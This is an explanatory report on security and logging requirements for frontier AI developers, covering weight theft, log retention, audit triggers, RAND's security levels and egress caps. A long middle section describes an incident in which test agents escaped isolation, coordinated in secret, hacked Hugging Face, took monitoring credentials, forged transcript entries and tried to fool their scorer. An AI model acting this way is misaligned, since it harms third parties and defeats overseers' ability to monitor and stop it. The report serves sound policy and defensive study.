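# Security and logging requirements for frontier AI developers: secure logs, retention, audit triggers and protection of model weights

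## What the requirements are and whom they would bind

Security and logging requirements for frontier AI developers are rules on how the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models must protect those models and what records they must keep. These companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The European Union and several US states have begun to impose some of these requirements, and researchers and legislators have proposed stricter ones. A full set would have four parts: protection of a model's weights against theft, logs that nobody can alter without being detected, fixed periods for keeping the logs, and legal triggers that give an authority or an auditor quick access to the logs.

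### Model weights

A language model is a neural network, a very long chain of simple arithmetic, and its weights are the numbers in that arithmetic. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes weights as the parameters that scale each signal as it passes through the network. Training adjusts these numbers until the outputs are good. The result is a set of files, which take up terabytes for the largest models, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND. Most of what a developer spends on data, research and computing goes into producing those files. RAND cites training cost estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, two leading models of 2023.

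Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. To run the model, the thief needs computing power, which RAND priced at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the model's architecture (the layout of the network), which an engineer might work out from the weights. The developer's usage monitoring and account bans don't work on the thief's machines, and further training can remove any refusals the developer built in. The developer also can't recall the file, because anyone who has it can copy it and every copy works without the developer. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports on Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

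Such copying is usually called exfiltration, a term that includes copying by outsiders, by insiders and by an AI model acting on its own. Weights are easier to guard than the knowledge of how to make them, because their size makes their movement easier to spot and most people who work with a model can use an interface that never gives them the file. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) contrast weights with a developer's techniques and design know-how, which are held in code, documents and people's heads and can be passed on in conversation. Better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The know-how is therefore worth stealing too, but rules on weight security mostly do not cover it.

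### What a log can record

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) defines a log as any record generated when someone uses an AI system, from prompts and answers to error codes. This researcher's definition is too narrow for a regulator because it leaves out records of who accessed the weights and how the developer trained the model. Five kinds of log matter here, one of which concerns agents, AI systems that carry out tasks through tools such as a browser or a command line.

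| Log | What it records | What it can settle after an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | Which account or machine read, copied or moved the files, when, and how much data | Whether a copy left, and through whose account |
| Training and evaluation runs | The data, methods and settings behind each version, and its test results | Whether a change in training caused the fault, and what the developer knew beforehand |
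| Agents' actions and reasoning | Tool calls, commands, pages read, and the model's written reasoning | What the agent did, in what order, and what set it off |
| User prompts and outputs | What users asked and what the model answered | Whether a user sought the harm, and whether others tried the same |
| Administrators' actions | Changes to permissions, keys and log settings | Whether someone opened a way in or switched off the recording |

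Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, identify which records help investigate which causes of an incident. They sort causes into faults of the system, circumstances of the task, and errors in how the agent read the situation or chose its actions. Within an agent's activity log, only the reasoning, the actions and the metadata (timestamps, identifiers) are relevant to all three. Their example is EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data. Public accounts do not establish whether the model mistook the hidden text for a genuine request or recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. Those two faults would call for different repairs, and investigators would need the prompts and the reasoning to tell which occurred. They should still read the reasoning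 with care, since a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer.

Training records help explain problems that arise from changes to a model. In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model flatter its users, and OpenAI said that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem in combination. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers to keep a change log for every version. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) makes a similar case for agents. It treats their incidents as trajectories, or sequences of steps, so a record of the final step alone explains little.

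A general duty to "keep logs" may not produce records that can explain an agent's decisions. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) reports that in regulated finance, most agent software produced logs good enough for debugging, but none, without extra engineering, recorded each decision well enough to meet a legal duty to explain it. Logs also create a security risk because they hold users' words and sensitive settings. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which has more than 100 contributors, repeats Google's warning that logs become targets for attackers and need separate protection.

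### Keeping the log and getting to see it

A retention period is how long a company must keep a record before deleting it. Where no law sets one, company policy does, and the defaults are short. OpenAI keeps the prompts and responses in its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days unless the law requires longer, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). Anthropic's default in 2025 was also 30 days, with up to two years for detected violations of its usage policies. Both companies offered approved customers agreements under which they store nothing by default. Google's cloud service for AI models always records administrators' actions, but it records who read the data only if the customer turns that log on. CSIS found that the laws and bills it compared generally require developers to keep compliance documents much longer, for the life of the model plus five years. A developer may therefore still have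 a description of a model's safeguards years after deleting the log of what the model did.

A preservation order is an instruction from a court or an authority to stop deleting specified records needed for a case or investigation. It cannot recover records that have already been deleted. An audit trigger is an event, defined in law or in a contract, that gives an authority or auditor the right to inspect records or systems. It differs from a duty to report an incident, under which the developer gives its own account of what happened.

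A hypothetical case shows how the requirements depend on one another. Suppose a developer's model weights total two terabytes. In March, an intruder using a contractor's password copies them out in small pieces over three weeks, at an average of about 1.1 megabytes a second, which is easy to miss in a large company's traffic. In June, a criminal group starts selling access to the model. The developer's report of the theft triggers a regulator's right to inspect the access log.

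If a developer deletes its logs after 30 days, inspectors who arrive later in the year will find no record of a theft of model weights in March. If it keeps the logs for a year but the intruder also gained access to an administrator's account, the March entries may be missing or rewritten, and an ordinary log would not show this. A tamper-evident log would reveal that entries had been changed or deleted, though it would not necessarily restore them. Without an audit trigger, the regulator has only the developer's word. If the records are accurate but the weights were unprotected, inspectors can learn what happened, but no one can reverse the theft. An egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a protected network in a given time, would slow the theft. At ten gigabytes a day, copying two terabytes of weights would take 200 days, giving the staff who watch the logs more time to catch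 it.

### How to write the rule

Legislators can prescribe specific controls. The EU AI Act does this for "high-risk" systems, a category defined mainly by use and distinct from frontier models. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically, and Article 26(6) requires the organisations that deploy them to keep the logs for at least six months. An inspector can quickly check compliance with both requirements. But a list of controls becomes outdated, and a company can satisfy it with logs of little use.

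A rule can instead prescribe an outcome and leave the means to the company. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, under which a signatory names the attackers it will keep away from its models and then adopts whatever measures that takes. These attackers must include at least outsiders who do not work for a state, and insiders, such as a model that tries to copy itself out. A rule of this kind goes out of date more slowly but is harder to check, because an inspector must judge whether the measures would stop an attack that has not happened yet. RAND's five security levels, which range from amateur attackers to the most capable states, provide a common scale for such judgments.

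California's SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a safety framework describing how it assesses severe risks and what safeguards it applies, including its security for unreleased weights. The developer must then follow its framework or face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have followed this model. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends the disclosure-based approach on the ground that companies hold much of the expertise and that rules written too early may entrench bad practice. Disclosure also produces evidence for better rules later, provided the government can check what companies disclose. The main weakness is that each company sets its own standard and can comply easily by promising little.

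A requirement's force also depends on its source. A statute binds every company within its scope, while a contract binds only its parties. A contract may give an auditor the right to inspect logs, or, like a customer's zero-retention agreement, forbid the developer to store them. Breaking a promise, such as the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments that leading AI companies signed in 2024, carries no legal penalty by itself. But law and voluntary commitments can overlap. SB 53 turns a company's published promise into a legal duty. The EU code is voluntary, but a developer that declines to sign it, as Meta did, must show by other adequate means that it complies with the AI Act.

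### Which developers the laws pick out

Most of these laws use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to determine whom they cover. SB 53 starts at 10^26 operations and adds stricter duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's threshold for its heaviest duties is ten times lower, at 10^25. CSIS, using May 2026 estimates from the research group Epoch AI, counted three models above the higher threshold and about fifteen more between the two.

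*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that compute is a poor proxy for capability. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, owed its gains to a different training method and to longer computation when answering. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold. Compute is also hard to define, since it is unclear whether to count what was used to generate artificial training data or on a run that failed and had to restart. Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead, for example those that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

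The argument for regulating companies rather than individual models is stronger for security rules than for most others. Careless vetting of staff is a failing of the company, whichever model is stolen, and an access log covers a network rather than one product. The drawback is that a spending test misses a small firm with a dangerous model. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a related objection in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill that relied on compute and training cost. He said smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones it covered. The EU's AI Office can address this problem by designating a model that falls below the compute threshold.

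### Developers that publish their weights

Some developers release their weights for anyone to download. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China do so, and OpenAI did with its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Protecting such "open-weight" models against theft serves no purpose after release, since, as RAND says, there is no longer any value in securing particular copies. SB 53 is consistent with this reasoning because it covers only unreleased weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the first International AI Safety Report as saying that nobody can roll back all the existing copies. A developer that chooses to release its weights therefore cannot recall them, just as it could not if they were stolen.

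Most usage logging ends when a model's weights are openly released. A developer that serves a model through its own interface can record prompts and block accounts, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that open-weight models generally allow no central monitoring. Whoever hosts a copy may or may not keep logs. Downloaders can also remove safeguards, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that attackers may study an open model to find flaws in similar closed ones.

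Before release, though, all four requirements can apply to an open-weight developer as to any other. A theft during testing would take away the developer's choice of whether to publish the weights. Records of training and evaluation remain useful after release because they show what the developer had tested and what it knew. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) bases its case for pre-release measures on the fact that a release cannot be undone, and the Singapore Consensus regards filtering dangerous material from training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove later.

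Open release also limits what closed developers can achieve by securing their weights. The Singapore Consensus puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the closed frontier, depending on the capability. If that gap persists and open-weight developers do not withhold a dangerous capability, even perfect security at a closed developer would keep that capability out of general circulation only for months, perhaps a year.

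## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026: what the logs showed and when

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal cybersecurity test got past their isolation from the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that four other services were affected. The incident tested logging and response more than the protection of weights. OpenAI had logs and alerts, but the people who saw them either let the test continue or knew only part of what had happened.

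The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it without some of the safeguards on its public products, to see the full extent of the models' skill. Most of the agents involved ran an unreleased research model, and a few ran the released GPT-5.6 Sol. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, published an independent analysis. OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the independent analysis is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

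### The signals and the delays

In its technical report, OpenAI traces the problem to 20 April, when agents first wrote a stray file to an internal software repository. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note there asking others for a file it lacked. The repository gradually became a message board for agents that OpenAI had intended to work alone. On 26 May agents used the repository to reach the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and some of the forbidden internet access.

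A month later, on 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using the repository as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents had gained administrator access to the repository the day before the alert, but OpenAI discovered this only on 5 July, after the agents' traffic had caused an outage of the repository. Responders took it offline, saved its storage and built a replacement, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents regained internet access just under 47 hours after the replacement came online.

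The first secrets were extracted from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and the extraction continued until 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's next alert came on 19 July. Its staff connected the two events on 20 July, and the company told the public on 21 July.

| Signal | What OpenAI did | Time until OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym (19 July, 17:37 UTC) |
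|---|---|---|
| About 26 May: a team sees an agent using the message board and the internet | Leaders handling the July outage did not know of the board | 54 days |
| 27 June: alert about scanning inside the research network | On-call staff let the run continue | 22 days |
| 5 July: alert and investigation after the outage | Rebuilt the repository and resumed evaluations | 14 days |
| 16 July: Hugging Face discloses an intrusion | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected | 3 days |
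| 19 July, 12:03 UTC: alert about unusual use of credentials | Investigated, then began stopping the runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |

OpenAI's alert of 19 July came 8 days and 7 hours after the first secrets left Hugging Face. It concerned agents' activity inside OpenAI's network, and OpenAI describes that activity as separate from the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off their access, OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn of its part in the attack.

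Agents gained further access in the five and a half hours after that alert. At 14:43 they began reading secrets from OpenAI's cloud credential store. They read 956 in all, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. By 16:00 they controlled one of the underlying machines, and at 16:48 one agent created a new administrator account. Anyone who holds the sensor credentials may be able to interfere with what the sensors record.

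### What people inside OpenAI knew

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary for general readers, attributes part of the failure to poor escalation. The leaders who ran the response of 5 July did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. Another team had seen an agent using such a board in late May, nearly six weeks earlier, and the responders of 27 June had also identified one.

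Without it, the outage looked like an ordinary security problem. Staff revoked the exposed credentials, blocked the known route to administrator access and, on 6 July, reported the flaw to JFrog, the repository's maker. These were sensible software repairs, but they did not address why models in a test were leaving one another messages. The rebuild wiped the message board only as a side effect, and agents had a new one within three days.

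OpenAI also had a tool that could have caught the behaviour earlier. Its chain-of-thought monitors, automated systems that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, already covered many of its largest training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these evaluations. In their reasoning, the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. One wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." OpenAI had recorded such passages but was not monitoring them at the time.

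The company wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the summary published the same day it wrote "should have". The stronger wording seems right for 27 June at least, because responders had by then linked the scanning to a particular run and could have stopped that run two weeks before the intrusion.

How long OpenAI kept its records also mattered. When it opened its investigation in late July, the first stray file was 91 days old and the late-May warning was about 55 days old. OpenAI could still date both, and it could date many events to the minute. If it had kept its research logs for only 30 days, its default for customers' prompts, the record would have begun in the third week of June, after the agents had learned to communicate and to reach the internet.

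### Matching the records of two companies

Neither company could have reconstructed the incident from its own records. Hugging Face knew that someone had broken in but had not connected the break-in to an OpenAI test. By 19 July, OpenAI knew that its agents were misbehaving inside its own network, but it had no sign that they had attacked Hugging Face. The companies had been in touch since 17 July, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face about OpenAI's own data.

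The intruder was identified by matching files from an account at a third company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, with evidence from Hugging Face's own investigation. Agents had used the account, which belonged to an Organization 1 customer, to store data and stolen credentials. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved from the account and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its intrusion. It had also found the same Organization 1 account and the network name of OpenAI's repository during its investigation.

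The network name pointed directly to OpenAI. If Hugging Face already had it on 17 July, the two companies could have made the connection three days sooner by exchanging technical evidence that day. A duty to keep logs would not lead to such an exchange, because each company would still hold only its half of the records. Either the companies have to compare their records voluntarily, or an authority has to be able to demand both sets and compare them.

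OpenAI saved the compromised repository's storage on 5 July, before the rebuild. On 20 July it copied the contents of the replacement repository, about 20 million files and folders, and set up a controlled process to preserve and then remove the public files in the Organization 1 account. It also wiped and reinstalled compromised machines. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down everything using the research model's family and locked the weights, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version, which suggests it had no complete list of copies when it first reported the shutdown.

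### What METR and Redwood Research could check

Hugging Face CEO Clement Delangue said on 25 July that he had asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Four days later OpenAI agreed to an outside review. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

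For the reviewers' first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts (records of everything an agent wrote, did and received back), which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The reviewers pointed out the gaps in this data in their second draft, and OpenAI then provided 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search. The reviewers ended up with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. They estimate that this covers a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

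METR found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents ran the research model. OpenAI's technical report emphasises the agents' search for solutions to the test, but METR concluded from their reasoning that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it on tasks that were impossible to solve. Hiding the answers would do little to stop agents with that motive. Investigators could distinguish the two motives only because the transcripts included the agents' reasoning as well as their actions.

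Some agents worked out how to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. METR found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined. Many agents wrongly expected the scorer to read their transcripts, and those that tampered said they aimed to deceive the scorer rather than human investigators. Every case METR caught was a small and obvious trial. METR found no successful deletion of past entries but could not rule it out.

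OpenAI, by contrast, writes in its technical report that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true if the graders and monitors read a different record from the transcripts OpenAI gave METR, or if OpenAI had not observed the cases METR found. A log of an agent's actions is weak evidence if the agent can influence what goes into it. A rule on such logs would need to require developers to record them from outside the environment the agent controls.

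Several other gaps limited the review:

- The transcripts had no times for individual actions. The reviewers estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.
- OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough access to make altering it feasible. METR thinks significant alteration unlikely.
- The reviewers couldn't question the research model, since OpenAI had encrypted it and withdrawn it from use. Locking up dangerous weights made the model safer to keep and harder to investigate.
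- There was far too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to analyse it. Those agents made mistakes, and METR could not exclude deception by a model that had itself taken part in the incident.

OpenAI also set the scope of METR's review. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material dated from 7 July or later. The review therefore excluded the late-May warning and the takeover of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation and its planned repairs, regardless of date. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, though METR states that, apart from removals it marks, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. The review provides a strong independent account of what the agents did, but the public depends on OpenAI to learn what its staff saw and decided. OpenAI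 hired the security firm CrowdStrike, among other advisers, to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's lawyers.

### Whether any authority was told

In describing its response, OpenAI says it told JFrog, Hugging Face and the public, and worked with other affected companies, but it does not mention any regulator or law-enforcement agency. It may have notified one confidentially, but no such notice is public, so it is not publicly known whether OpenAI gave one under a legal duty.

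California's SB 53, which was in force at the time, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". OpenAI may have had to report the July events under this law if they met its definition. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, adopted in May 2026, has a section on such incidents and on reporting them externally. Fifteen days from 20 July would have ended on 4 August, about three weeks before OpenAI published its technical report.

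### The pauses and the new monitoring

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the pause on 18 August and also attributed it to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. The largest planned training run stayed on hold after the two weeks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also begun rewriting its main safety document.

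In the new monitoring system, small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning, its actions and their order. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. For the most serious alerts, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. In August, the monitoring requirement covered all training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. By November, it covered all internal uses involving tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

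The pause rule is probably a bigger change than the faster alerts. On 27 June staff had a genuine alert and saw no need to stop. The new rule would have required them to justify continuing, at least if the system had classed the alert as severe. On 19 July, a pause 30 minutes after the alert would have come more than two hours before the agents began reading OpenAI's secrets.

OpenAI puts the overhead of monitoring on this scale at roughly 20% of the computing used to run the monitored models, with wide variation between tasks. The figure gives regulators a first idea of how much computing compulsory monitoring might require. It covers live analysis, not log storage, and a smaller developer might not get the same ratio.

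OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, had it been running in July. This is plausible, given how openly the agents reasoned. But OpenAI made this judgment after using what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, and a monitor adjusted with knowledge of one attack will tend to do well on that attack. The claim also assumes that someone would have acted on the page, which did not happen on 27 June.

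On 20 September, a month after OpenAI announced its 30-minute rules, another of its research models got out of a restricted training environment. The agent kept running for 2.5 hours, according to Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026), and the kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*). Eight days into the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

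OpenAI has since moved its frontier training offline. Its *Control Room* describes a central halt system that connects to every research job in which a model is producing output and can stop that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the halt system itself goes down, the models stop too. The 35 seconds don't include the time taken to raise an alert and decide to intervene, which could still be hours. No human decision is needed when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, because jobs then stop automatically, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

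All of these figures come from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research did not assess the repairs, and no outside test of the alert times, the halt system or the 20% overhead is public. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes attacks on the new containment using OpenAI's own strongest models, but this testing was internal. An auditor could check the 30-minute and 35-second figures fairly easily from timestamped records of alerts, pages and halts that OpenAI's staff and models could not alter unnoticed. The claim about July would be harder to check, because an auditor would need the original transcripts, the monitor as it stood in August, and some attacks that OpenAI had not used to improve it.

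## RAND's security levels and the SL5 standard for protecting model weights

RAND's 2024 report on model weights introduced five security levels, SL1 to SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) provides detailed draft requirements for the top level. Both documents are written for company security teams, so a legislator who borrows from them will face some problems that neither was written to solve.

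### How RAND made the scale

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 people. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were six government security specialists, six security experts from industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier companies, and two specialists in insider threats.

The researchers first sorted attackers into five classes, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), according to their money, skill, staff and existing access. They then listed 38 "attack vectors", or ways an attacker could get at a model's weights, in nine categories. They included a method if they found evidence of its use in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for uses that remain secret.

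| Category | Vectors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Attacking software that the owner has not updated; using flaws unknown to the vendor ("zero-days") |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking staff out of a password; finding keys left in public code |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Backdoors in encryption or login software |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a second, less secure copy of the weights |
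| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Prompts that make a system run code; training an imitation on the model's answers (distillation) |
| Reaching isolated data or networks | 3 | Reading signals that leak from equipment; wiretaps |
| Physical access | 7 | Planting a device; an armed break-in |
| Supply chain | 3 | Tampering with equipment or code that the developer buys |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery; extortion; placing a trained candidate in a job |

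The experts then scored the vectors from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. Each score is an estimate of how likely a single operation using that vector is to succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. RAND held workshops where the experts could debate the scores, then took a rough average. RAND assigned each defensive measure to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for the attack it counters. Eight vectors scored 1 for the three weakest classes and higher for OC4 or OC5, so they matter to a company worried about states but not to one worried only about criminals.

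The scores are least reliable for the strongest attackers, because the experts disagreed about what states can do, especially about leaking signals and how freely states can use zero-days. They largely agreed about ordinary hacking and about OC1 to OC3. If anything, the scores may be too low. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before discovery, and many of its national security interviewees said that the great majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public.

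### What each level requires

The levels are cumulative, so the table lists only the main additions at each step.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks (OC1) | Access for relevant staff only; a log of who opened the weights; multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort (OC2) | Encrypted weights, on servers only; hardware login keys; logs that accept new entries but no edits; an outside penetration test |
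| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | A few central stores; hardened interfaces; approval by at least two people for sensitive code; insider controls; red-teaming by an elite outside team |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state and state-sponsored groups (OC4) | Physically separate storage; a hardware cap on outgoing data; confidential computing; log protection in hardware |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | A network with no outside connection, except for production use; armed guards; nobody works on the system alone |

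Security starts to change how researchers work at SL3, because from this level on even authorised staff can't simply open the weight files. They work through an interface that takes a request and returns a result, such as a text reply to a text prompt. The interface must have no obvious "copy" function and must also be hard to abuse. For example, an engineer could extract all the weights by repeatedly running harmless-looking code that returns one chosen weight at a time. RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights under an output limit, at most 50 access the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 make copies. Some of the experts wanted the total cut to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible.

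Reducing access also limits what insiders can do. Everyone at an SL3 company has a background check, and those with access to the weights go through extensive screening every six months. Colleagues can also notice warning signs. RAND cites a US defence study which found that people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data out. The outside red team, which attacks the company as a real enemy would, receives the system's design, its code and an employee's login so that it can act as an insider.

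At SL4 the company stops relying on software at the most critical points. Logs leave the protected system through a data diode, a device that physically passes data in only one direction, so an intruder cannot edit them afterward. The company waits at least 24 hours before applying changes to the interface code, which gives colleagues time to spot a malicious one. It needs around 100 security staff with the power to overrule product managers.

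RAND also asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each must hold even if all the others have failed. Testers attack each layer separately, and the whole system fails the test if any layer fails.

### Egress limits

An egress limit sets a minimum time for copying a model's weights out. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, has one terabyte of weights, or eight trillion bits. If outgoing traffic can't exceed 10 megabits a second, copying them takes 800,000 seconds, a little over nine days.

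The time defenders have to stop a theft is therefore the size of the weights divided by the cap. Whether nine days is enough depends on how quickly the developer notices a problem. OpenAI's alert in the July incident came after 8 days and 7 hours. A developer that took that long would catch the thief in this example with about a day left.

But a thief may not need the whole terabyte. Models still perform decently with only four bits per parameter, and stealing them in that form would halve the transfer time to under five days. Many large models consist of partly separate "experts", and RAND warns that a quarter of the weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities. It therefore advises developers to plan as if the weights were at most a tenth of their real size.

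| Cap on outgoing data | Time to copy one terabyte | Time to copy a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 2 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 9 days |
| 5% of the weights a year (about 13 kilobits a second) | 20 years | 2 years |

The last row is RAND's example for SL4. Its two-year margin is not excessive, because intruders often go unnoticed for that long. The hardware applies the cap to all network connections together, so a thief can't get around it by using several. At SL3 the cap applies only to particular interfaces. A researcher might upload any code to a server that returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour, and would need about 285 years to extract the terabyte.

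A low cap also makes theft easier to detect. Stolen data counts toward the same cap as legitimate traffic, so a company that knows how much data its own work should send out can look for the excess. Thiergart and colleagues recommend this accounting, but they treat the cap as the final safeguard because it still works when a theft goes undetected.

The cap is hard to apply to a commercial model because the model has to send out a lot of text. If a token takes about four bytes, the 5% cap allows roughly 400 tokens a second, enough for eight users at 50 tokens a second each. A popular service producing a million tokens a second would need at least 32 megabits a second. A thief who took over that connection could copy the terabyte of weights in less than three days, or a tenth of it in seven hours. The company can't set the cap below what its customers use. A larger model helps, since ten terabytes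 take ten times as long to copy, but the advantage shrinks if demand for the service grows too.

This probably explains much of what RAND calls a heated debate among its experts. Some thought output caps were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would ruin legitimate use. Both groups can be right about different systems, because a very low cap is workable for a research cluster that returns test scores but not for a public chatbot.

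A developer can also restrict what kind of data leaves the system instead of how much. An SL4 interface runs on simple, specialised hardware that accepts only a few kinds of request, and monitors look for output that no human could read. An intruder who controls the machine behind the interface might still disguise weights as ordinary text. Caps on outgoing weights also don't stop distillation, in which an attacker poses as a customer and trains an imitation on the model's answers. RAND addresses distillation separately, with limits on how much each account can query the model. It also warns that caps may stop working altogether if much smaller models become dangerous.

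### Confidential computing and weights bound to hardware

A developer can encrypt weights on a disk or while they move between machines, but the chips need them unencrypted to run the model. With confidential computing, the chip decrypts the weights only inside a "trusted execution environment", an isolated area that the rest of the machine can't read.

In RAND's version, the sealed area creates the decryption key and never releases it. The area runs only audited code with a valid digital signature, and that code can output only the model's answers. An administrator who controlled the rest of the server still couldn't copy the weights. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the most promising next step, although it wasn't ready for commercial use in mid-2024.

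As of 2026, the protection built into AI chips still fell short of what SL5 needs, according to Thiergart and colleagues. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory protection and code checking depend on the server's main processor, so an attacker who defeats that processor may defeat the protection too. Chip vendors also design the protection to stop remote attackers, but not people with physical access to the machine. In a "composition attack", a hijacked server sends the chip a series of permitted operations that are each harmless but together leak the weights.

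Researchers have shown ways to close some of these gaps. With Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, the owner doesn't have to trust the main processor, and the chip checks that tasks arrive in an approved order. Alternatively, a developer can merge many small operations into larger blocks and verify that no combination of them leaks. This needs no cooperation from chipmakers but complicates the developer's software.

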